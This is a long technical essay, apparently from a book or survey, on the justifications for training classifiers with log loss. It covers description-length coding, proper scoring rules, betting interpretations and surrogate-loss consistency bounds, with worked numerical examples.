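The first part of the message, which describes the parameters, can be short in one code and long in another, and the data don't determine which code to use. Prequential coding avoids this choice by never sending the parameters. Alice codes each label with a model trained only on the labels before it. Bob decodes the label, then repeats the training step to get the model he needs for the next one.

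Suppose a model predicts the labels 1, 1, 0, 1 in order, with no inputs. It estimates the probability of a 1 from the frequency in the earlier labels, after adding one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0. The four labels receive probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, whose product is 1/20, so the message takes 4.32 bits. The maximum-likelihood estimate from all four labels is 3/4, and with it the labels would take 3.25 bits. The difference of 1.08 bits, before rounding, is the regret, the extra code length from having to learn the frequency along the way. For a smooth family with k parameters, the regret is typically about (k/2) log₂ n bits, so ten parameters add around 50 bits with 1,000 labels. More flexible families therefore have higher regret, even without an explicit penalty for complexity.

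This formula requires k to be much smaller than n, which rules out most neural networks, but one can still measure the code length directly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) did so for two standard image sets with ten classes each. Prequential coding reduced the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, or 2.1% of their original length. It reduced those of CIFAR, a set of small photographs, to 45,300 bits, or 27%. The networks had learned real patterns, even though their parameters would take up far more space than the labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) plots the log loss on the next label, which falls as the number of training examples grows, and describes the model's share of the code length as the area between this curve and its final level.

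Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested whether the regret predicts how well a network does on new images. Over 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, which is the loss on new images minus the loss on the training images. The best of six other measures reached 0.84. Part of this correlation follows from how the regret is defined. It is the prequential code length, which adds up losses on images the network has not yet trained on, minus the final training loss, so it is itself a kind of generalization gap. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors from the regret. For training without randomness, the bound includes a term for describing which examples were in the training set, and that term alone is so large that the bound allows an error on every test example.

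Minimum description length gives a reason to judge a classifier by its log loss on labels it hasn't seen. It is a weaker argument for minimising log loss on the training set, because training loss leaves out the bits needed to describe the model.

### A guarantee for any sequence

One part of the information-theoretic case makes no assumption about where the labels come from. Suppose there are N predictors, and P₁, …, P_N are the probabilities they give to the whole sequence of labels. A Bayesian mixture gives the sequence the average of these probabilities. The average is at least 1/N times its largest term, so

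P_mix = (P₁ + … + P_N)/N

P_mix ≥ P_best/N

−ln P_mix ≤ −ln P_best + ln N

The total log loss of the mixture is at most ln N above that of the best of its N predictors. For 1,000 predictors, this is 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, which is also how much Alice would need to send to tell Bob which predictor is best. The bound covers the whole sequence, so over a million labels it comes to 0.000007 nats per label.

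For each new label, the mixture takes a weighted average of the N predictions. Each predictor's weight is proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the labels so far, so predictors that do badly soon get little weight, and the best predictor need not be known in advance. The bound doesn't require the labels to be independent or random, and it would hold even if an opponent chose them to make the mixture predict badly. If all N predictors are poor, though, the mixture can be poor too.

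The guarantee applies to averaging, but maximum likelihood uses a single set of parameters. In the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate after two labels gives a 1 probability one, so the third label has probability zero and its log loss is infinite. The imaginary labels in the example above prevent this and make the predictions equal to those of a Bayesian mixture over all possible frequencies.

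John Kelly of Bell Labs showed in 1956 that the same quantity appears in gambling. Suppose a bookmaker pays three times the stake on whichever of three labels occurs, and a gambler bets all her money each round, divided in proportion to her predicted probabilities. Each round multiplies her money by 3q, where q is the probability she gave to the label that occurred. After n rounds, the logarithm of her money has changed by n ln 3 minus her total log loss. If the true probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and she knows them, her money grows by about 6% per round in the long run. If she uses the wrong predictions from the table, she loses about 11% per round. In these terms, the bound for mixtures means that someone who divides a sum equally among 1,000 gamblers ends up with at least a thousandth of what the best gambler would have had if given the whole sum.

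### Short codes and few errors

A model that gives a shorter code can make more errors, so a user who wants few errors may have no interest in code length. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. It makes no errors, and encoding the labels with it takes 74 bits. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 95 questions and 0.1 on the other five. It makes five errors, but encoding the labels takes only 18 bits. The second model is the better choice for storing the labels or betting on them, but a user who acts on the most probable answer should choose the first.

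If a classifier's top answer is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least one bit to the code length. The second model's code length is 18 bits, so it can make at most 18 errors. A low enough log loss therefore guarantees few errors, but among models with moderate log loss, the one with the shortest code may not make the fewest errors.

One of Yan and colleagues' designs used a code that uses one bit for a token if a small model ranked it first, and at least three bits otherwise, so they wanted the model to rank the correct token first as often as possible. Fine-tuning it with log loss on the file they wanted to compress raised the share of tokens it ranked first from 47.7% to 55.3%. They then added a term that penalises the model whenever the correct token's score does not exceed the highest score among the other tokens by a set margin,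 and the share rose to 56.5%. They measured these shares on the same file, not on new text. Log loss accounted for most of the improvement, even though minimising it shortens an arithmetic code and does not directly maximise the share of correct first guesses.

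## The decision-theoretic case: log loss as a reward for honest probabilities

Kelly's gambler gets the fastest long-run growth by dividing her money according to the probabilities she really believes. Decision theorists study which losses similarly reward a forecaster for reporting the probabilities she believes. Suppose an employer pays a weather forecaster a fixed fee minus a loss that depends on her forecast and on the weather. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70% but announcing 90% would lower her expected loss, she will probably announce a number she doesn't believe. Training a classifier raises the same problem, because it moves the predictions towards whatever makes the average loss small, and those predictions may not be the true probabilities.

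### Proper losses

Let ℓₖ(q) be the loss if the prediction is q and class k occurs. If the true probabilities are η, the expected loss is

L(η, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ℓₖ(q)

A loss is proper if, for every η, no prediction has a lower expected loss than η itself. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss. For log loss, L(η, q) − L(η, η) is the KL divergence, which is positive unless q = η, so log loss is strictly proper. Squared error is also strictly proper, since the difference is Σₖ (ηₖ − qₖ)². Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, since it depends on q only through which class has the highest predicted probability.

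Some natural-looking losses are not proper. One example is 1 − q, where q is the probability given to the class that occurred. For the blurred photograph, with η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the honest prediction has an expected loss of 0.54, but (1, 0, 0) has only 0.4. Training on this loss would push a model towards giving one class a probability of 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a similar warning about the version for continuous quantities.

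The theory began in 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed squared error for scoring weather forecasts. I. J. Good proposed the logarithm in 1952, and Border's *Convexity and incentive design* credits him with proving that it is strictly proper. In 1956 John McCarthy described all strictly proper losses but gave no proof. Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971, the same year that Leonard Savage made such losses a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

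### Savage's characterisation

We write G(η) for L(η, η), the expected loss of the honest prediction. For a fixed prediction q, the losses ℓₖ(q) are constants, so L(η, q) is a straight line in η for two classes and a plane for three. If the loss is proper, this line or plane touches the graph of G at η = q and never falls below it. G is therefore concave, and the line or plane is tangent to it.

The construction also works in reverse. Take any concave function G, draw its tangent at q, and read off the height of the tangent at the points where one class is certain. These heights are the losses:

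ℓₖ(q) = G(q) + ∂G/∂qₖ − Σⱼ qⱼ ∂G/∂qⱼ

For example, let q be the predicted probability of rain and G(q) = 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.7, G is 0.42 and its slope is −0.8. The tangent there has height 0.42 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.18 at q = 1 and 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.98 at q = 0. These are the squared errors of a 70% forecast, summed over the two classes (rain and no rain), if it rains and if it doesn't.

Under Savage's characterisation, every proper loss arises this way, subject to some technical conditions on infinite values. The loss is strictly proper if G is strictly concave. (Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of losses, so their function is convex.) The excess risk of predicting q is the gap at η between G and its tangent at q. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. If G is the entropy, the loss is log loss and the gap is the KL divergence. If G is 1 − Σₖ qₖ², the loss is squared error and the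 gap is the squared distance between η and q.

Any bounded, strictly concave function gives a strictly proper loss, so there are infinitely many such losses, and propriety alone is no reason to choose log loss. They all have the same best prediction but can rank imperfect predictions differently. Propriety also does not guarantee that training reaches the best prediction, so trained networks may not be calibrated. Since trained models are always imperfect, the choice among proper losses matters. There are three main arguments for log loss.

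### Scoring only what happened

Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the class that occurred. With three or more classes, it is the only strictly proper local loss, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, credit this result to José Bernardo, who published it for continuous quantities in 1979. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, traces the version for classes to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and gives a short proof. Suppose the loss is f(q), where q is the probability of the class that occurred. With three classes, the expected loss is

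η₁ f(q₁) + η₂ f(q₂) + η₃ f(1 − q₁ − q₂)

If the loss is proper, the expected loss has its minimum at q = η, so its derivatives with respect to q₁ and q₂ are zero there. This gives η₁ f′(η₁) = η₃ f′(η₃) and η₂ f′(η₂) = η₃ f′(η₃). These equations must hold for all possible η, so x f′(x) is a constant, −a. Therefore f′(x) = −a/x and f(x) = −a ln x + b. McCutcheon also shows that the result holds without assuming f is differentiable.

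The argument fails with two classes, because the probability of one class determines that of the other, so every loss is local. The condition then reduces to η f′(η) = (1 − η) f′(1 − η), which squared error also satisfies.

Locality can change which forecast wins. Suppose the first of three classes occurs:

| Forecast | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | 0.734 | 0.406 |

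The first forecast gave the true class slightly more probability, so it has the lower log loss. It has the higher squared error because it put all its remaining probability on one wrong class. This left the true class tied with that wrong class, whereas the second forecast made the true class clearly the most probable. A user who only wanted the most probable class would therefore prefer the second forecast.

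McCutcheon defends locality with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The possible outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's probabilities are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and Beatrice's are (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), so they agree about the coin but not about the die. The coin lands heads. As with the cat photograph, the even split has the lower squared error (0.135 against 0.14), so Beatrice scores better because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Their log losses are equal because both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

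A result about betting markets also favors log loss. In a market scoring rule, each trader replaces the current probabilities with new ones and receives the resulting improvement in the score. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* states that only the logarithmic version lets people bet on one event given another without changing the probability of the given event. Suppose the market starts at Amy's probabilities, and a trader wants to bet that a six has an even chance given tails, with no money changing hands if the coin lands heads. Under log loss, the trader can do this by moving the market to Beatrice's probabilities, which keep heads at 0.7. Under squared error, the same move would earn the trader 0.005 if the coin lands heads. To cancel this payment, the trader would have to lower the probability of heads to about 0.694, despite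 having no new opinion about the coin.

The main argument against locality is that some wrong answers are nearer the truth than others. If 20 millimetres of rain fall, a forecast centred on 19 seems better than one centred on zero, even if both gave 20 the same probability. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have proposed losses that take such distances into account. The same objection applies to squared error on unordered classes, because squared error treats all wrong classes alike. So locality is a good reason to prefer log loss to squared error if the classes have no natural order and the user wants to know which forecast the evidence favours, but a weaker reason if near misses are useful.

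### A mixture of users with different costs

With two classes, we can't distinguish between losses by locality, but we can by the harm that wrong decisions do. Let q be the predicted probability that a patient is ill, and suppose a doctor treats the patient if q is at least some cutoff c. Treating a healthy patient does harm c, and leaving an ill one untreated does harm 1 − c. If the true probability of illness is η, the expected harm is (1 − η)c with treatment and η(1 − c) without it, so treatment is better exactly when η is above c. A cutoff of 0.01 suits a doctor for whom a missed illness is 99 times as bad as a needless treatment.

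Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, present a theorem that every proper two-class loss is a weighted mixture of these costs, provided that a perfect prediction has zero loss. Gneiting and Raftery trace a version of it to Mark Schervish in 1989. If the patient is ill, the doctors who make a mistake are those with cutoffs above q, so the loss is

ℓ₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to 1

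where w(c) is the weight on cutoff c. For log loss, w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). The integrand is then 1/c, and the integral is −ln q. For squared error the weight is constant, and it is 4 if we add the squared differences for both classes. Zero-one loss has all its weight at c = ½.

Log loss and squared error have the same weight at c = ½, but they differ greatly near 0 and 1:

| Range of cutoffs | Total weight under log loss | Total weight under squared error |
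|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.6 |

Log loss weights cutoffs evenly on the log-odds scale, while squared error weights them evenly on the probability scale. The difference matters most for rare events. Suppose the true chance of an illness is 1% and a model predicts 0.1%. This misleads only doctors whose cutoffs lie between these two numbers. The excess squared error is 0.00016, the same as for predicting 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. The excess log loss is 0.014, about 87 times as much as for predicting 50.9% in that second case.

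Whether this is an advantage depends on the user. Someone who screens for a rare and deadly illness needs to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Someone who always acts on the more probable class only needs to know whether the probability is above 50%, so log loss puts most of its weight on cutoffs that are irrelevant to them. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen argued in 2005 for choosing the weights according to how serious each kind of error is. Log loss is a sensible default when this is unknown and one kind of error may be much worse than the other, but a user who knows how serious the errors are may do better with other weights.

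### A bound on other losses

Someone who trains a model often doesn't know how others will use or judge it. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for two classes, a low excess log loss guarantees a low excess risk under many other losses. The other loss must meet these conditions:

- It is strictly proper, and a perfect prediction has zero loss.
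- It may go to infinity as the probability of the true class goes to zero, but more slowly than 1/q.
- It is a convex function of the predicted probability for each label.
- It has three continuous derivatives.

For any such loss, the excess risk is at most w(½)/2 times the KL divergence. Painsky and Wornell's *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) shows that convexity limits how fast the weight can grow as the cutoff q approaches 0 or 1. The weight is at most w(½)/(2q) for q below one half and w(½)/(2(1 − q)) for q above. Both limits are at most w(½)/2 times 1/(q(1 − q)), which is the weight of log loss at q. Since this holds at every cutoff, the same factor bounds the excess risk.

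For squared error, this constant is 2. Comparing the weights directly gives 1, because log loss has a weight of at least 4. No bound holds in the other direction, because squared error is bounded and log loss is not.

The conditions exclude some important losses, such as zero-one loss, which is not smooth. They also exclude a loss that underlies boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. This loss is not convex in q, and its weight, 1/(c(1 − c))^(3/2), grows faster near 0 and 1 than the weight of log loss. No constant makes the bound hold for it. The sum of log loss and squared error, however, meets all the conditions and bounds the same losses as log loss. The theorem is therefore a good reason to consider log loss safe, but not to consider it the only safe choice.

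With more than two classes, Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound for divergences that are a sum of one term per class, using the same function g for each. The divergence must be smooth and convex in the prediction, and the constant can be any number above g″(1). If g″(1) is infinite, there is no bound. For squared error, g(p) = p² and the result is

KL(η‖q) ≥ ½ Σₖ (ηₖ − qₖ)²

For the blurred photograph and the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the left side is 0.029 and the right side is 0.01. Another of their theorems assumes a condition on second derivatives instead of convexity, and also covers some divergences that are not sums over classes.

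Painsky and Wornell describe slower convergence as the tradeoff for this universality. As predictions approach the true probabilities, the excess log loss can shrink no faster than the excess of the losses it bounds, up to a constant factor.

Painsky and Wornell also tried the idea on 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The weather bureau's forecasts had a squared error of 0.0676 (counting one class only) but an infinite log loss, because it sometimes rained when the bureau had forecast a zero chance of rain. They adjusted the forecasts with a logistic regression trained with log loss on January data. Log loss fell to 0.234, squared error was almost unchanged at 0.0675, and the error rate at the bureau's own cutoff of 35% rose only from 8.98% to 9.01%. This is weak evidence for log loss in general, since a sigmoid never outputs zero and almost any adjustment of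 this kind would have removed the infinite loss, but it does show that the infinite loss could be avoided with almost no effect on the other two measures.

### The infinite penalty

The rain forecasts illustrate the main objection to log loss: one forecast of zero for an event that then happens outweighs any number of good forecasts. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an improbable event impossible. He also objected that log loss is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Usually nobody has good grounds for choosing 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice can decide which of two theories gets the better score. Shuford and colleagues, who favoured the logarithm in other respects, asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity.

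McCutcheon replies that the penalty is infinite only for a probability of exactly zero. If an event given a probability of one in a trillion happens, the loss is about 40 bits. Someone who gave an event no chance would bet against it at any odds, and could lose without limit. Small differences in tiny probabilities matter little on average if the events really are rare. If a tossed coin lands on its edge once in 100,000 tosses and a forecaster says once in ten billion, her excess log loss averages about 0.0001 nats per toss.

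The softmax prevents probabilities of exactly zero, so for classifiers the concern is large losses rather than infinite ones. An example whose label received a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, as much as 131 examples whose labels received 0.9. If the label is right, the model made a serious mistake, and anyone who bet on its prediction would have lost money, but if the label is a clerical error, the same large loss pulls the model towards the error. McCutcheon's reply is convincing where the labels are reliable, but a bounded loss such as squared error limits the harm a single wrong label can do.

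### Training on other proper losses

Any strictly proper loss can replace log loss in training. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews recent work that does this, much of it for models whose likelihood is too hard to compute. One example is a model that gives a density for images only up to an unknown constant. Log loss requires that constant, an integral over all possible images. The Hyvärinen score uses only derivatives of the log-density, so the constant drops out. This score helped make diffusion models practical for generating images. Other models turn random noise into samples but have no density that is easy to evaluate. Researchers train these models with kernel scores, which they can estimate from the samples alone, and use the models in weather forecasting and other fields.

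These reasons for avoiding log loss seldom apply to an ordinary classifier. Its normalising constant is the sum in the softmax, which has one term per class and can usually be computed directly. Waghmare and Ziegel also mention that Shao and colleagues (2024) explored training language models with squared error and the spherical score, another strictly proper loss.

A loss that looks like a reasonable alternative to log loss may not be proper. In survival analysis, researchers predict how long patients will live, but some patients leave the study while still alive, so researchers know only that they survived at least until then. This often makes the likelihood hard to compute, so researchers proposed adapted versions of squared error and related losses instead. Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that several of these are not proper, so a model could lower its expected loss by predicting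 the wrong survival times. They also proved that the log-likelihood for such incomplete data is proper, and proposed a practical way to train with it.

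## The learning-theoretic case: log loss as a tractable substitute for counting errors

Strictly proper losses suit users who want accurate probabilities. But many users only want the predicted class to be right as often as possible, so the obvious loss for them is the zero-one loss. Learning theory still gives them two reasons to train on log loss. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is usually too hard for a computer, and a model whose log loss is close to the lowest possible also has an error rate close to the lowest possible.

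### Why it is hard to minimise errors directly

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score s, which is a weighted sum of the input variables plus a constant, and predicts the first class if s is positive. A small change in the weights usually changes none of the predictions, so the number of errors stays the same. The gradient of the error count is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged.

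Trying every possibility isn't practical either. Linear classifiers can divide 100 typical examples into two groups in about 35 trillion ways with 10 input variables, and in about 10²¹ ways with 20. If one of these divisions has no errors, the standard method of linear programming finds it quickly. If none does, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every data set would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) cites four papers that prove results of this kind, the earliest from 1995.

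The usual way out is to minimise a surrogate loss. Let the label y be +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and let m = ys, which is called the margin. The prediction is right if m is positive, and the zero-one loss is a step that drops from 1 to 0 as m passes zero. The log loss is

φ(m) = ln(1 + exp(−m))

This function is convex and falls smoothly as m grows. For a linear classifier, the total log loss is therefore a convex function of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and gradient descent can reach it.

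A neural network's score is not a linear function of its parameters, so log loss is not convex in them and this guarantee no longer holds. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe wrote in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks, which is no longer true. Log loss still has a useful slope in a network, even on bad mistakes. At m = −10 the model gives the right label a probability of 0.000045, and the slope of the log loss with respect to the score is almost exactly −1. The slope of the squared error on the same probability is −0.00018, so training on squared error hardly corrects the examples that the model gets most wrong. This fits the slower training under squared error that Solla and colleagues observed in 1988.

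### Which surrogates lead to the right class

A surrogate that is easy to minimise is useful only if minimising it also minimises the error rate. Each error adds at least one bit to the total log loss, so the error rate can't exceed the average log loss in bits, but this bound is weak if the labels are noisy. Suppose the first class has a probability of 0.7 at every input. The best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, but the lowest possible average log loss is 0.88 bits, so even with unlimited data the bound only guarantees an error rate of at most 88%. A better bound has to compare the excess log loss with the excess error rate, each measured from its lowest possible value.

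We can start with a single input. If the first class has probability η there, the expected loss of the score s is

C(s) = ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, requiring the score to be zero or have the wrong sign raises the lowest expected loss. (This is different from having calibrated probabilities.) They prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

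One half of the proof uses the slope of C at zero, which is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above ½ and φ′(0) is negative, C is falling at zero, so some positive score has a lower expected loss than zero does. Since C is convex, no negative score has a lower expected loss than zero does. The same argument with the signs reversed covers η below ½.

The other half concerns losses with a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(−2m) for negative margins and exp(−m) for positive ones. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but for every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero. A model trained on it would give the same score to an input where the first class has a probability of 0.6 and one where it has a probability of 0.4.

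Log loss has a slope of −½ at zero, so it passes the test. The score that minimizes expected log loss is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above ½.

A loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is Bayes consistent, meaning that for every source of data, any sequence of models whose excess surrogate loss goes to zero also has an excess error rate that goes to zero. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) had already shown that several popular losses lead to the best classifier, at a time when researchers mostly regarded convex surrogates as a computational trick. These losses include log loss, the squared loss (1 − m)², the exponential loss exp(−m) used in boosting, and the hinge loss of support vector machines. Bayes consistency is therefore a reason to accept log loss, but not to prefer it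 to the others.

### How many errors a given excess log loss allows

Suppose a classifier chooses the less probable class at some input. It is then wrong with probability max(η, 1 − η) when it could have been wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), so its excess error there is θ = |2η − 1|. Its score is zero or has the wrong sign. The best such score is zero, which has a log loss of ln 2 whatever the label. The lowest expected log loss of any score is the entropy of the label, whose two probabilities are (1 + θ)/2 and (1 − θ)/2. The excess log loss at this input is therefore at least

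ψ(θ) = ln 2 − entropy = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)]

Bartlett and colleagues call ψ the ψ-transform of the loss. For any convex, classification-calibrated loss, it is φ(0) minus the lowest expected loss.

To simplify the formula, note that ψ and its slope are both zero at θ = 0, and that its second derivative is 1/(1 − θ²), which is never below 1. So ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2. Since ψ is also convex, applying it to the average excess error gives no more than the average of ψ over the inputs, and that average is at most the excess log loss. Therefore

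excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess log loss)

An excess log loss of 0.02 nats allows an excess error rate of up to √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. An excess of 0.0002 nats allows up to 2 points. Reducing the bound on excess error by a factor of 10 therefore requires reducing the excess log loss by a factor of 100.

The bound can be almost exact. If η is 0.6 everywhere, a model that always predicts a probability just below 0.5 always chooses the less likely class. Its error rate is 60%, when the lowest possible rate is 40%, yet its excess log loss is only 0.0201 nats. A second model that always predicts 0.7 has a slightly higher excess log loss, 0.0226 nats, but no excess errors. Bartlett and colleagues show that no better bound based only on the excess loss holds for every data distribution.

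Users can rarely apply the formula to a trained model. They can measure its log loss on new examples, but to get the excess they would have to subtract the entropy of the labels, which they don't know. They can also measure the error rate directly on the same examples. The bound is more useful as a reason to expect that lowering the log loss will eventually lead to few errors.

Squared error on the probabilities gives the same square-root bound with the same constant, so the bound isn't a reason to prefer log loss. If a model picks the wrong class, its prediction q is at least θ/2 away from η, so its excess squared error, summed over the two classes, is at least 2(θ/2)² = θ²/2. With two classes, the excess squared error is also never larger than the excess log loss, so for any given model the bound from squared error is at least as tight. The advantage of log loss here is computational, because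 squared error is not convex in the score when a sigmoid converts the score to a probability.

### Tighter bounds when the labels are less noisy

The worst case above requires inputs where the two classes are almost equally likely, so that a small error in the predicted probability can change the predicted class. If a photograph almost certainly shows a cat, a model's probability has to be badly wrong before it predicts another class, and an error that large adds a lot of log loss.

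Suppose η is never between 0.25 and 0.75, so θ is at least 0.5 at every input. The ratio ψ(θ)/θ rises with θ, so it is at least ψ(0.5)/0.5 ≈ 0.26. The excess error rate is then at most 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 times the excess log loss, with no square root. The table gives the largest excess error rate that each assumption allows, in percentage points:

| Excess log loss (nats) | No assumption about η | η never between 0.25 and 0.75 | η never between 0.1 and 0.9 |
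|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.0002 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In the worked comparison of log loss with squared error, where the true probabilities were 0.731 and 0.982, the average excess log loss with 1,000 training examples was about 0.0005 nats. At that value, the square-root bound allows up to 3.2 percentage points of excess error, and the bound for these less noisy labels allows up to 0.2. The actual excess error was essentially zero, because any positive value of the parameter gave the right predictions.

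Real data probably contain some inputs with η close to ½. Bartlett and colleagues therefore use a milder condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, which only requires such inputs to be rare. If the share of inputs with η within ε of ½ (but not equal to it) is at most a constant times ε^β, the excess error rate is at most a constant times the excess log loss raised to the power (1 + β)/(2 + β). When β = 0, the condition excludes nothing and the power is ½, as before. The power rises to 2/3 when β = 1 and approaches 1 as β grows. Training doesn't use β, so the better bound holds even when β is unknown.

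The shape of the loss also affects how fast the excess loss falls as the training set grows. For strictly convex losses such as log loss, with bounded scores and suitable model families, Bartlett and colleagues prove rates faster than the 1/√n that standard arguments give. This is one reason not to rank losses by their ψ-transforms alone. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that a loss with a less favourable ψ can still reach a low error rate sooner if its excess falls faster during training.

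### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the classifier computes one score per class and chooses the highest. *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) extends the definition of classification calibration to this case and proves that it is again equivalent to Bayes consistency. The paper also shows that several natural multiclass extensions of calibrated two-class losses are not calibrated.

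One failure is a loss proposed by Crammer and Singer in 2001, a version of the hinge loss. It is zero if the score of the right class exceeds every other score by at least 1, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall. Suppose a very blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.4, and a dog or a rabbit with probability 0.3 each. If the model gives the cat a score of a, between 0 and 1, and the others zero, the loss is 1 − a for a cat and 1 + a for either of the others. The expected loss is

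0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a

The best choice of *a* is therefore zero, which leaves all three classes tied. Raising the cat's score helps only if its probability is above one half. Tewari and Bartlett show that replacing the hinge loss with a smooth loss doesn't fix this.

Another of their examples fails even though its loss is smooth. The scores must add up to zero, and the loss is exp(−s), where s is the score of the right class. Suppose the probabilities of three classes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The model can give the third class an enormous negative score and the other two enormous positive ones. The expected loss then approaches zero whichever of the two scores is higher, so minimising it need not put the more probable class first.

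Log loss with a softmax avoids both problems because it is strictly proper and the softmax keeps the classes in the same order as their scores. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, gave conditions for consistency with several classes and noted that some methods that meet them also estimate the conditional probabilities. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári later proved that the two-class bound for log loss holds for any number of classes.

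The square-root version has a short proof. Suppose class i is the most probable, but the model chooses class j, and let θ = ηᵢ − ηⱼ. Since the model gave j at least as much probability as i, its errors on these two classes add up to at least θ:

|ηᵢ − qᵢ| + |ηⱼ − qⱼ| ≥ θ

By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least half the square of the total absolute difference between two distributions, so the excess log loss is at least θ²/2. Averaging over inputs gives the same bound as for two classes, and the number of classes doesn't appear in it. For the blurred photograph with η = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), θ is at least 0.3 for any wrong choice, so every prediction with an excess log loss below 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats gives the cat the highest probability. The prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, has an excess log loss of 0.029 nats.

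### Guarantees for a given model family

A computer can easily minimise the log loss of a linear classifier, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard. This is compatible with Bayes consistency, which guarantees that low log loss leads to few errors, because that guarantee assumes a model family rich enough to get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible log loss. Linear classifiers often can't get that close, so the one with the lowest log loss may not be the one with the fewest errors.

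Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency*, showed that the difference matters. They compared the Crammer–Singer loss, which is not Bayes consistent, with a loss that is, and which adds up a separate yes-or-no log loss for each class. On some data that a linear classifier could label perfectly, linear classifiers trained on the Crammer–Singer loss did much better. (The consistent loss in this comparison was not the softmax log loss.)

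An H-consistency bound tries to fill this gap by comparing a model with the best member of its own family, which theorists call H. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, proved the first such bounds for log loss with several classes. They assume that the family treats all classes alike and is complete, meaning that its scores can take any real value at any input. If the family also contains the best possible predictor, the result is

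error rate − lowest error rate in H ≤ √(2 × (log loss − lowest log loss in H))

In general, each side of the bound has an extra term, the minimizability gap. For log loss, this gap is the lowest expected loss that a single member of the family achieves over all inputs, minus the lowest expected loss attainable if a different member could be chosen for each input. The bound adds this gap to the excess log loss under the square root, and adds the corresponding gap for the zero-one loss to the excess error rate on the left.

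The gap limits how tight the bound can be. If the gap is 0.02 nats for log loss and zero for the error rate, the bound allows 20 percentage points of excess error even for the member of the family with the lowest log loss, and more training data will not reduce that number.

For complete families, the bound is also less new than it looks, because it reduces to an inequality that Ávila Pires and Szepesvári had already proved. In such a family the scores can take any value at any input, so for each input some member predicts the true probabilities. The average of the separately chosen lowest losses is therefore the entropy of the labels, and the gap is the excess log loss of the best member. Adding the gap back turns the comparison with the best member into a comparison with the best possible predictor. The same happens to the error rate on the left side of the inequality.

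The new approach is more useful when the scores are bounded. Suppose a family can only predict probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the true probability of the first class is 0.99 at every input. The best prediction is 0.95 everywhere, so picking a different member for each input doesn't help and the gap is zero. This best member still has an excess log loss of 0.025 nats. The ordinary square-root bound therefore allows 22 percentage points of excess error, even though the model chooses the more likely class at every input. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, points out limitations in recent bounds of this type for log loss and extends the theory to families with bounded scores.

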